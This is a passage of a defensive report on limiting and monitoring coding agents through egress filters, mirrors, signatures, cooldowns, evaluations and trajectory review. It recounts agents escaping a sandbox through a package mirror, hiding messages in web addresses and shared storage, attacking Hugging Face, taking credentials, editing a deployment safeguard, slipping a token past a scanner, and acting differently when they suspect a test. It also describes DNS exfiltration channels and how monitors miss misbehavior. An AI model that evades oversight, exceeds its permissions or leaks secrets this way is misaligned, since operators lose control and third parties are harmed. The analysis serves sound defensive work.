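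Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy that doesn't decrypt it can detect that a command is contacting GitHub, but not whether the command is fetching the company's code or posting a password in a stranger's project. Filtering by numeric address is even less precise than filtering by host name, because unrelated sites can share an address. Wang and Zheng therefore consider address lists necessary but not sufficient. Their sandbox, Sandlock, can also apply rules to the page requested and to the request's method, which indicates whether the request reads or changes something. For encrypted traffic, this works only if the programs in the sandbox accept a special certificate that lets the proxy decrypt their connections. The proxy can then read everything they send, which makes it a more valuable target for attackers.

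The cloud version of Codex can limit an agent to the methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which are meant for reading, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. This would stop an agent from publishing a package or opening a pull request in the usual way. But the agent could still send data out by putting it in the web addresses it requests. When OpenAI reviewed its training runs after the Hugging Face incident, it found agents encoding messages to one another in web addresses. The limit also interferes with ordinary work, since git commonly uses POST, a method for sending data, even to download changes.

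### Malware that reports to its owner

ChainDrop, the npm worm of August 2026, shows why a list of permitted destinations works better than a list of forbidden ones. Unit 42 (2026), the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group, watched the attacker change the worm's server during the campaign. The attacker registered a new domain at 15:15 UTC on August 4, and Unit 42 saw the first connection to it 55 minutes later. The worm looks up its server's address on the Ethereum blockchain, so copies already running could find the new domain without an update. Blocking only the old domain would not have stopped connections to the new one, but neither domain would have been on a developer's list of permitted sites.

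Blocking the server also cuts off the attacker's next instructions, because after the worm sends stolen data, it runs any code that the server returns. (When Unit 42 sent the server a test message, the reply was empty.) A strict filter stops both the theft and whatever the attacker planned to do afterwards, without having to detect the worm.

However, the worm can also send data through GitHub. Unit 42 found 453 public repositories across five accounts that matched this behavior and recommends blocking both channels. Few software companies can block GitHub entirely. A proxy that decrypts traffic could allow requests only for the company's own repositories. But somebody would have to keep the list of allowed repositories up to date, and developers who use other people's code would often need exceptions.

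Under the transfer test, egress filtering therefore relies on malware needing to contact a destination that ordinary work doesn't. ChainDrop's own server was such a destination, but GitHub, which it also used as a channel, was not.

### Harm through a permitted service

The assumption is much weaker for an agent that oversteps, because it may not need to send data to anyone outside. If the PocketOS agent's work required access to the company's hosting provider, a filter would have allowed the request that deleted the database. Likewise, the agents that used a colleague's credential in Lim and Neo's test were opening pull requests on GitHub, as the user had told them to do.

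Filtering would have helped more in AISI's and Anthropic's tests, where agents with an open internet connection attacked strangers. With a short list of permitted hosts, those agents could not have directly contacted the companies and maintainers they attacked. A filter is therefore still worth having for an overstepping agent, mainly to protect other people's systems.

Even then, the protection depends on which other hosts are on the list. Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package on PyPI, which many Python projects need to install packages. A filter that checks only the host would treat publishing a package the same as installing one.

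An attacker who hijacks an agent to steal data can choose to receive it through a site the agent is probably allowed to use. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can create a path for stealing data. It adds that its proxy relies on the host name a program supplies, so a program that disguises its destination may get past the list of allowed domains.

### Sandbox, mirror, internet

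When a sandbox can use other services, its boundary extends to everything it can reach through them. OpenAI concluded this after its agents, blocked by an outbound filter, got onto the internet through the package mirror. Denying direct access was not enough, it found, because shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links could all provide indirect paths. Rapid7, a security company, similarly counts mirrors and build systems as part of the boundary if they sit between an agent and the internet.

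A small graph makes the problem easier to see. Let each system be a point, and draw an arrow from one system to another if the first can send it requests:

- **Sandbox → mirror.** The agent needs this connection to install packages.
- **Mirror → internet.** The mirror needs this connection to fetch packages it doesn't have yet.

The mirror is the only entry on the sandbox's list of permitted destinations. But the mirror connects to the internet, so the sandbox might reach any public server through it. A check of only the sandbox's own connections misses this indirect path.

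The mirror normally contacts the internet only to fetch packages, so its internet connection is of little use to an agent. If a flaw in the mirror lets the agent choose where the mirror connects, the agent can use it like a direct internet connection. An agent can look for such a flaw while it works, whereas a worm's author would have to know about it in advance.

Some paths don't require a flaw in any system. If an agent can start a deployment by submitting a change to GitHub, the graph also contains the path sandbox → GitHub → build server → production. To find out what a filter permits, an operator therefore has to check what each service on the list can contact and what it will do on request, then repeat the check for each service it can contact until there are no new ones.

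A cautious operator would assume every arrow is usable unless something besides the service working correctly prevents it. Real companies have far more than three systems, so under this assumption the boundary quickly becomes very large. That is a reason to permit fewer services, even if each looks harmless.

### Two paths out of ChatGPT's code sandbox

In 2026, the security company Check Point reported two indirect paths out of the environment where ChatGPT runs code. The first used name lookups, in which a program asks a server to translate a website's name into a numeric address before connecting to it. Check Point's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes how the environment blocked ordinary web traffic but allowed these lookups, which pass through outside servers. The researchers used them to carry data out and commands in.

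In one demonstration, Check Point built a customized version of ChatGPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded lab results and asked for help with them. Check Point's server received the patient's identity and ChatGPT's medical assessment, while ChatGPT told the user it had sent the data nowhere. No approval request appeared, because OpenAI's safeguards covered only the official ways of sending data out.

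OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished deploying a fix on February 20, 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone had exploited the problem maliciously. The demonstration relied on an attacker's instructions, so it is evidence about hijacking and doesn't show how often an agent would look for such a channel by itself. But any code in the sandbox could have used the channel, whoever wrote it.

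Other sandboxes should close this path because they don't let the code inside them look up arbitrary names. Claude Code's proxy checks a name against the list before looking it up. Sandlock looks up each permitted name once, when the sandbox starts, and keeps the result.

The second path led from one user's sandbox to another's. Check Point Research described it in *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, published on September 8, 2026. Sandboxes from different accounts could not contact each other, but they could all contact the same internal package service. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that a sandbox could attach notes to items in this service and any other sandbox could read the notes. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session*, an attacker could move the data without a stolen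 password or a server under their control.

OpenAI's agents had used a package mirror to leave messages for each other in much the same way. In the graph, a shared service that stores data connects every sandbox that can write to it to every sandbox that can read from it. A filter on internet traffic can't detect this exchange because the data never leaves the company's network.

### How small is a token?

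Name lookups move data slowly, so a defender might leave such channels open and limit how much each sandbox can send. That limit stops large files from getting out, but credentials are small enough to fit within it.

Suppose a token consists of 40 random characters, each a digit or an upper- or lower-case letter. There are 62 possibilities for each character, so the token contains

40 × log₂(62) ≈ 238 bits,

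or about 240 bits, which is 30 bytes. Almost any permitted request has room for that. An 80-character line of plain text takes up 640 bits. ChainDrop puts stolen tokens in public commit messages, the short notes that developers attach to their changes, where other copies of the worm search for them.

A limit on outbound data low enough to stop an agent from leaking a token would also stop its work. With an allowance of one megabyte a day, a sandbox could send out more than 33,000 tokens. Even if the filter left the agent only one bit of choice per request, such as which of two permitted files to ask for, the agent could send out a token in 240 requests, and installing a single project's dependencies can take hundreds of requests.

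Volume limits are still useful when the data is large. The private file that agents downloaded from Hugging Face was 731 megabytes, about 24 million times the size of the token. OpenAI's redesigned network includes alerts for unusual volumes, which could detect a transfer of that size.

The calculation matters most for malware, hijacked agents and agents with their own aims, since an overstepping agent usually tries to use a token, not smuggle it out. There are exceptions, such as OpenAI's long-running model, which got an authentication token past a scanner that had blocked it. If an agent can read a secret and send anything out, the operator should assume the secret can leak. The reliable protection is to keep the secret out of the sandbox and, if the agent needs to use it, provide a credential broker.

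### What current coding agents permit

The main products have very different network defaults:

| Coding agent | Outbound access by default |
|---|---|
| Claude Code on a developer's machine | No filter, because the sandbox is off |
| Codex on a developer's machine | None for the commands it runs |
| Codex in the cloud | Full access during setup, then none |
| GitHub's Copilot cloud agent | GitHub, and a recommended list of sites for downloading dependencies |

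OpenAI lets users of local Codex turn on network access and then restrict it with a list of allowed and denied domains. In the cloud version, users can allow everything, write their own list, or start from a ready-made one called "Common dependencies". This list has about 70 domains, including github.com, google.com and azure.com. It saves a lot of trial and error, but several of the sites on it let anyone with an account publish data, so it is much better at blocking connections to an attacker's private server than at preventing leaks.

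Copilot's firewall always permits the hosts that Copilot uses to work with GitHub, so the channel that ChainDrop used as an alternative is always partly open. When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request, listing the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. An unexpected address may be the reviewer's first sign that the agent has left its task. However, GitHub acknowledges that the firewall covers only processes that the agent starts.

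Since April 2026, organization administrators have been able to configure Copilot's firewall for all their repositories, according to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026). They can also prevent individual repositories from adding allowed destinations. By default, though, the firewall is still configured separately in each repository.

Docker's sandboxes for agents instead block addresses on private networks by default. This protects internal services that were not designed to be exposed to untrusted programs and removes many arrows from the graph, but it does not block paths through public services. Docker also warns that an allowlist containing only package registries would cut the agent off from its own model. An agent whose harness runs inside the sandbox always needs at least one outside connection.

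#### When the filter gets in the way

Claude Code's documentation gives the most detail about what a filter breaks. Most database drivers and ordinary SSH connections ignore the proxy, so they fail even if their destination is on the list. Docker doesn't work inside the sandbox at all. The documentation often suggests running the affected command outside the sandbox, where it has the user's full access and no network filter. If that command runs a script in the project folder, Claude can edit the script first.

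When Claude Code's sandbox blocks a connection, the model receives the name of the blocked host and may request to rerun the command outside the sandbox. The user normally has to approve the rerun, but not if a rule already permits the command or if Claude Code is in the mode that skips permission checks. Rerunning helps developers whose tests have stopped working, but it also gives an agent inclined to get around obstacles a built-in way past the filter. Companies that rely on the sandbox for security should use the setting that disables these reruns.

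The sandbox covers only shell commands, so the list doesn't limit Claude's built-in tool for reading web pages. To put everything behind one filter, the operator has to run the whole harness inside a container or virtual machine.

### Closing the indirect paths

Stronger designs remove arrows from the graph instead of checking the traffic on them more carefully. Each makes the agent less useful or more expensive to run:

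| Design | What it closes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch packages before the run | The path from the sandbox to the mirror | The agent can't install anything that nobody foresaw |
| Fill the mirror in advance and disconnect it | The path from the mirror to the internet | Someone has to choose and update every package |
| Make the mirror read-only | Notes that agents leave for one another | Agents can't store finished builds for later runs |
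| Give each run its own mirror and credential | Sharing between runs | More machines, more storage and slower starts |
| Filter at two independent layers | Direct connections, if one filter fails | Every new destination needs two changes |

Fetching packages before the run is probably the best tradeoff for ordinary coding. Codex does this in the cloud, where setup scripts install dependencies before the agent starts. Most fixes to an existing program need only the packages it already uses. If the agent needs another, it can stop and ask a person to add it to the setup. That interruption is a real drawback for new projects, where choosing libraries is part of the work.

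This order protects against the agent but not against a malicious package. The network is fully open during setup, which is when install scripts run if the package manager allows them. Before the agent does anything, a worm could send out any credentials it finds. A filter that allows only the registry during setup would help, as would keeping credentials out of that stage.

A read-only mirror that fetches missing packages on demand still has a path to the internet, so a company that runs many capable agents needs to disconnect the mirror too. Giving each run its own mirror limits the damage further, because a run that compromises its mirror gains nothing another run can use. Each mirror also needs its own storage, or the agents will still share a service.

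Two independent filters, like those OpenAI now uses, are much better than one if a flaw or configuration mistake disables the first. But they don't close a path that both allow. If both allow connections to a mirror with internet access, the sandbox still has a path to the internet through that mirror.

Wang and Zheng suggest splitting a job into stages with different permissions, which Sandlock lets an operator do. The stage that reads private data has no network access, and the stage with network access receives only what the first passes on. The networked stage then can't leak a secret, even through a very small channel, unless the first stage passes the secret along. This works for jobs with a natural break, such as summarizing private logs and then searching public documentation for the error. It works poorly for debugging, because an agent may have to read a private log, query the live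 service and return to the log several times before it finds the fault. Wang and Zheng concede that a legitimate step often needs private data, outside communication and untrusted text at once.

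## Can an agent be vetted and monitored the way packages are?

Few companies can close every path out of a sandbox, so they also need to anticipate how an agent is likely to behave and notice when it misbehaves. Package security does both. Developers lock versions, check signatures, wait before installing and run suspicious code in test environments, while scanners look for malware that gets through. Each of these defenses has a rough counterpart for coding agents, but most of the package defenses work because a package is a fixed file that does much the same thing wherever it runs.

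### Fixing the version of a model

A lockfile protects a project because the same code usually does the same thing next week. A company can also fix a model's version if the provider offers dated versions or the company runs an open model itself. This fixes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training and uses to compute its output. But the agent can still behave differently from one session to the next, because the task, the project's files and the error messages change, and most products add some randomness to the model's choices.

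During the Hugging Face attack, agents running on the same models made different choices. OpenAI reports that some agents read the message board, concluded that the others were doing something unethical, and refused to take part. One agent hesitated because attacking Hugging Face might be unauthorized, but continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Only two models took part in the attack, so OpenAI could not have predicted from an agent's model version whether it would join.

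Pinning the version still has some value because it prevents the provider from changing the agent's behavior without notice and keeps earlier tests relevant. But a company should pin the harness, instructions and permission settings along with the model, because they can affect the agent's behavior as much as the weights do. In tests by Qu and colleagues, the same model overstepped far more often in one harness than in another.

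### What a signature can prove about a model

A signature on a model's files proves who supplied them and that nobody has altered them since. It is worth checking when a company downloads an open model, because an attacker could publish a tampered copy under a familiar name. But a signature is no evidence of what the model will do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, ran on genuine OpenAI models.

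Evidence about behavior would be more useful to a buyer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers document the risks in a structured form before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI is still working towards that. A buyer would also have to read and judge the argument, whereas an installer can automatically reject a package with a bad signature.

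### Does it help to wait before adopting a new model?

A cooldown works when somebody else encounters the harmful behavior first and gets the package removed. Waiting a few weeks before adopting a new model would reveal its common bad habits, since other users would complain about them, but it would help much less with rare and serious ones. Suppose a model seriously oversteps in one session out of 50,000. After a month of use elsewhere, somebody has probably encountered the problem. But the next company to adopt the model still faces the same chance in every session, because nobody can delete the behavior from the model the way a registry deletes a package. If the developer retrains the model, that produces a new version with no track record.

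Companies also need a way to hear about one another's incidents. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary process for disclosing misbehavior, along with six reports on behavior from the previous six months. This is the nearest counterpart to the public warnings that a cooldown relies on. However, it covers only one developer, and other companies can't turn a report about an agent into an automatic block the way they can with a malicious package's name and version.

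A developer can run something closer to a cooldown by having its own staff use a model first. OpenAI gave its long-running model to a limited group of employees, paused access when the model misbehaved, and restored access after adding safeguards. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempts to get around them. This wait is more informative than an outside customer's because the early users give the model the long tasks that bring out its problems, and somebody monitors the results.

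Waiting can also do harm if the new model behaves better than the old one. In one of OpenAI's tests, agents in simulated workplaces ran into a barrier such as a refused permission. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 19% for GPT-6 Astra. A company that waited a month before switching would have spent that month with the worse-behaved model. Dependabot avoids a similar problem by letting security fixes skip the cooldown, but few new models are better than the old ones in every respect.

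### Tests before release

Researchers often run a suspicious package on an isolated machine and record what it does. This works well for malware that acts during installation, since its behavior tends to show up within minutes. The counterpart for a model is pre-release evaluation, in which the developer gives the model many tasks and measures how often it misbehaves.

OpenAI's pre-release evaluations did not catch the failures of its long-running model. The model took an hour to find a way out of its sandbox, so a 20-minute test would have missed the escape. OpenAI then built new tests from the failures it had seen and found that better results on them led to safer behavior in real use. Such tests can only be built for kinds of failure that somebody has already noticed.

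Another approach is to test a new model on old work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees' past sessions, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo it. Another model simulated the tools they used. A monitor then rated each result for misbehavior on a scale from 0 to 4, where level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's results and 73 of Sol's at level 3, and none from either model at level 4.

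This is better evidence about everyday use than invented dilemmas, because employees had asked for the work. But the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, a worsening that Astra's total doesn't show. The method also replays only the last turn, so it may miss problems that develop over a long session.

Some malware stays inactive when it detects a test environment. A model may similarly behave better when it suspects a test. Astra's written reasoning showed such suspicion in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the sessions in which either model had expressed suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags at level 3 than Sol, so openly expressed suspicion doesn't explain the improvement. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception, found signs of suspicion in 41 to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning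 setting. It concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra in either direction.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring, replays of past work and auditors who try to provoke bad behavior, and explains the limits of each. A company that uses agents could run at least the replays itself, since they require only its own past sessions, a copy of the projects involved and someone to check the results.

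### When every step looks normal

A malware scanner looks for known malicious code or for actions that a normal package has no reason to take. For example, a library for reading spreadsheets should not open a cryptocurrency wallet. Coding agents have legitimate reasons to take a much wider range of actions, including many that a scanner would flag in a package.

In one of OpenAI's simulated sessions, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret token in the running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service. Reading settings and checking messages are both ordinary parts of debugging, but nobody had given Astra permission to take the token. In another session, the user wanted to deploy an emergency fix from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed deployments only from the main branch, so Astra edited the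 deployment script to make an exception. A rule that raised an alarm whenever an agent edited a deployment script would catch this, but it would also interrupt every developer who maintains such scripts.

Hegelich and colleagues compared checking each step separately with tracking the sequence, using 12 simulated five-stage attacks and 12 harmless workflows. Even an idealized policy that checked each step against the task missed 4 of the 12 attacks. A cruder rule, which tracked only whether the agent had touched untrusted text, blocked 83.3% of the harmless workflows. The team's own system, which records where each piece of data came from, blocked every attack and no harmless workflow. The test is small, and its attacks come from an outside adversary, but it suggests that tracking past steps can cause as many problems as it solves if too little is recorded.

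### Reviewing a whole trajectory

In trajectory review, a second model receives the task and the actions taken so far, and judges where the run is heading. OpenAI adopted this after its long-running model got an authentication token past a scanner that checked individual actions. OpenAI's reviewer can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if it was a false alarm. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt less often.

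The reviewer usually also sees the agent's written reasoning, while malware comes with nothing similar. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors perform far worse when they see only actions and final outputs. The GPT-6 Astra system card says that actions alone are often enough to identify highly destructive behavior, but that the reasoning helps distinguish an honest mistake from a deliberate act. Reasoning is still an imperfect guide, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that monitoring is less reliable with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

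Developers can also monitor the computations inside a model. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means earning credit for a task in a way its designers didn't intend. Goodfire built small detectors, called probes, that pick up this signal while the model is working. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports that the company's internal monitoring now starts with such probes, followed by a model that reviews behavior, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. A company that rents a model through a provider's service generally has no access to the model's internal computations, so it has to rely on the provider to run the probes.

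Reading everything closely would be expensive. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that after the Hugging Face incident, METR had to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long, and about 1.2 million file fragments from the message board. METR used AI agents for much of the analysis, at a cost of roughly $400,000, and then had to check whether those agents had reported correctly.

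### How many alerts would be real?

Serious misbehavior is rare, so even an accurate reviewer can produce mostly false alarms. Assume, for illustration, that a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a month and that 10 of them include a serious unsanctioned action. The reviewer flags 90% of the bad sessions and 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore raises 9 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, and the share of alerts that are real is

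9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%.

Checking every alert would take about 168 hours at ten minutes each, which is roughly a full-time job. Someone who finds one real problem in every 112 alerts will probably start to skim, as users do with approval prompts.

Now assume that a slower, more careful reviewer examines only the flagged sessions. It confirms 90% of the real problems and dismisses 99% of the false alarms:

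| | One reviewer | Two reviewers in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Real problems that reach a person | 9 of 10 | About 8 of 10 |
| False alarms that reach a person | About 1,000 | About 10 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 45% |
| Time to check all alerts | 168 hours | 3 hours |

The second reviewer reduces the alerts to a manageable number but misses another real problem. The example is also optimistic, because it assumes the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes. If they run on similar models, both may flag the same harmless sessions.

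These numbers are all invented, and OpenAI's results suggest that false alarms can be much rarer than 1%. Its monitor gave level 3 flags to 0.063% of Astra's simulated sessions, so even if every flag was wrong, the false alarm rate at that level would be far below 1%. But the monitor flagged 13.6% of sessions at levels 1 and 2, more than any staff could read. An earlier version reviewed tens of millions of coding trajectories in about five months and raised only about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them caused by deliberate tests, according to AiNews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*.

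A low alert rate might mean that agents rarely misbehave, or that the monitor misses much of their misbehavior. IT Brief Australia reported that OpenAI could not yet confidently measure how much its monitor missed in real traffic. Misses are harder to count than false alarms because somebody has to find the bad sessions that produced no alert. A company can estimate the miss rate by planting known examples of misbehavior among real sessions, or by having people read a random sample of the sessions that passed. The random sample is the fairer test, but if only one session in 10,000 is bad, people would have to read an enormous number of sessions to find a few misses.

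As of the Astra system card, OpenAI's monitor had assigned its most severe rating, level 4, only by mistake or in artificial tests. Level 4 means that an action seems to belong to a broader misaligned plan. Responders who get a level 4 alert have good statistical reason to expect another false alarm, but if they act on that expectation, they will also dismiss the first real one. The decision to pause a run should therefore depend on how much damage the run could do as well as on how likely the alert is to be correct.

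### Would monitoring have stopped the Hugging Face attack?

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Similar monitors existed in July and covered many training runs and most of the company's internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the attack began. OpenAI also ran Codex's automatic reviewer on some of the recorded runs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

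Both results come from OpenAI's own tests on an attack it already understood. OpenAI says it used what it learned in the investigation to improve its monitors' ability to recognize this kind of behavior. That is a sensible way to prepare for a repeat, but it makes the result weak evidence about a different kind of attack.

The estimate also concerns only when an alert would have arrived, and responders would still have had to act on it. In June, they traced an alert to the right evaluation but let the evaluation continue. Even an alert early enough to protect Hugging Face could have come too late for other victims. The agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on July 11. Exactly 24 hours before that, agents had already been running commands on the CyberGym application hosted at Modal for about 20 hours. OpenAI's estimate was "more than a day", so the alert could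 have come earlier than that.

### Instructions and training

OpenAI measured a more than 100-fold drop in attacks when it used a released product's harness and instructions instead of the simple, generic instructions it uses for research models. This result also comes from the company's own tests after the incident. OpenAI changed the harness and the instructions together, so the result doesn't show how much the wording contributed.

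AISI's tests of Astra isolate the effect of wording better. AISI gave the model difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in scope, Astra carried out attacks outside its task in 60 of 499 runs. When a small change to the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. AISI cautions that Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, which could have affected its choices with either version of the instructions.

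Astra considered the scope of its task in its reasoning in every run that AISI checked for this, but it still often exceeded that scope. It frequently asked the user for permission, and sometimes went ahead after getting only automated replies. So some of the failures don't come from ignorance of the rule.

Instructions also seem to help most with models that behave badly without them. OpenAI tested four models on office tasks that it had deliberately made confusing, with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. The table gives the share of runs with an unintended harmful outcome:

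| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy more than halved the rate for the three older models but made little difference to Astra, which did better without the policy than the others did with it. OpenAI trains Astra to be careful with consequential actions, and that training probably explains most of the difference. Astra showed similar improvements in other tests. OpenAI planted tempting but forbidden targets in the hardest ExploitGym tasks, and Sol mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. In a test with a simulated message board full of improper instructions from other agents, Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none.

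OpenAI is now extending this training to situations like those in July. The company rewards models for recognizing that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and it is building exercises that teach them to distrust unauthorized instructions. This training addresses a cause of the incident that better isolation doesn't, because agents that can give up on an impossible task have less reason to try to escape their isolation.

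However, neither instructions nor training sets a hard limit on what an agent can do. Suppose an agent attacks something outside its task in one session out of 1,000, and better instructions reduce that rate 100-fold. A company that runs a million sessions a year would still see about 10 attacks, down from about 1,000. Withholding a permission from the agent's token would block every attack that needs that permission, unless the service that checks the token had a flaw. A test with no failures doesn't rule out attacks either, since a model that misbehaves once in 10,000 runs will usually complete 500 runs without misbehaving.

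The effect of an instruction can also fade during a session. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training them specifically on this helped. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder about scope had much less effect after three turns. Harnesses could repeat the most important limits before risky actions, which adds little overhead and doesn't rely on the model remembering them from earlier in the session.

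OpenAI regards a model's alignment as the main protection against misbehavior and monitoring as an additional layer. That priority makes sense for a developer with millions of users, because training improves every session at once. A company with one production database has more to gain from giving the agent an access token that can't be used to delete the database.

### Is the alert about the task or about misconduct?

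When a scanner identifies a malicious package, responders remove it without asking whether it was doing its job. When an alert concerns an agent, they must first decide whether the agent was doing what it was assigned. OpenAI had told its agents to exploit software, so it wanted to see some attack code and scanning. An observer could tell the misconduct from the assigned work by its target but not by its technique, because neither OpenAI's package mirror nor Hugging Face was part of any task.

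Responders can make this judgment quickly only if someone has recorded which systems each run may touch, which credentials it may use and who is responsible for it. Otherwise, they have to reconstruct the scope from the agent's instructions while the agent is still working. OpenAI is also adding decoys to its research environment. If an agent uses a fake credential that no task needs, it has almost certainly left its task, whatever else it did. Defenders have long used decoys against intruders, and the technique suits agents too because nobody has to predict how they will misbehave. Decoys will miss an agent that misuses only its real permissions.

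#### Stopping the runs and keeping the records

Pausing an agent by mistake usually wastes only some working time, so responders can pause first and investigate afterwards. OpenAI's 30-minute limit follows this logic, and the company is working on stopping evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page. But suddenly stopping an agent while it is changing a live database could cause damage, so the operator should plan a safe stopping point in advance.

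Stopping one agent may not be enough if others share its model or its discoveries. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work with the family of models behind most of the attack, then found another version still in use and shut it down on July 29. A company can't stop runs it doesn't know about. OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom page lists Control Room, a system announced in November 2026 for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

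Before cleaning up, responders need to save the records where the agents can't write. The known tampering attempts in the Hugging Face incident did not affect the logs that OpenAI's monitors use, but a harness that keeps its only log in the project folder would lack that protection.

#### Revoking access and removing leftovers

As with the latest Shai-Hulud worms, responders should stop an agent before they revoke its tokens, unless revoking them is the fastest way to prevent serious harm. A running agent that loses its token gets an authentication error, and several of the documented incidents began with a similar obstacle.

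Responders then have to revoke every credential the agent could read, found elsewhere, or created, including other companies' credentials. Signing keys are especially important because anyone who has one can make new credentials after the old ones stop working.

Anything agents leave in shared storage can restart the problem after the agents have stopped, as the signing key left on OpenAI's mirror did. Clearing the message board alone would not have removed that key, so responders need to search every place the agents could write, including caches, folder names and accounts at outside services, or rebuild those systems from clean copies. OpenAI removed the known leftovers and also rebuilt the compromised cluster, its database and its storage.

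A model that was training during an incident may also have learned from it, as OpenAI's research model did from the first message board. Cleaning the servers does not remove what the model learned. OpenAI moved the model's weights to restricted storage, a step that has no equivalent in the response to a malicious package.
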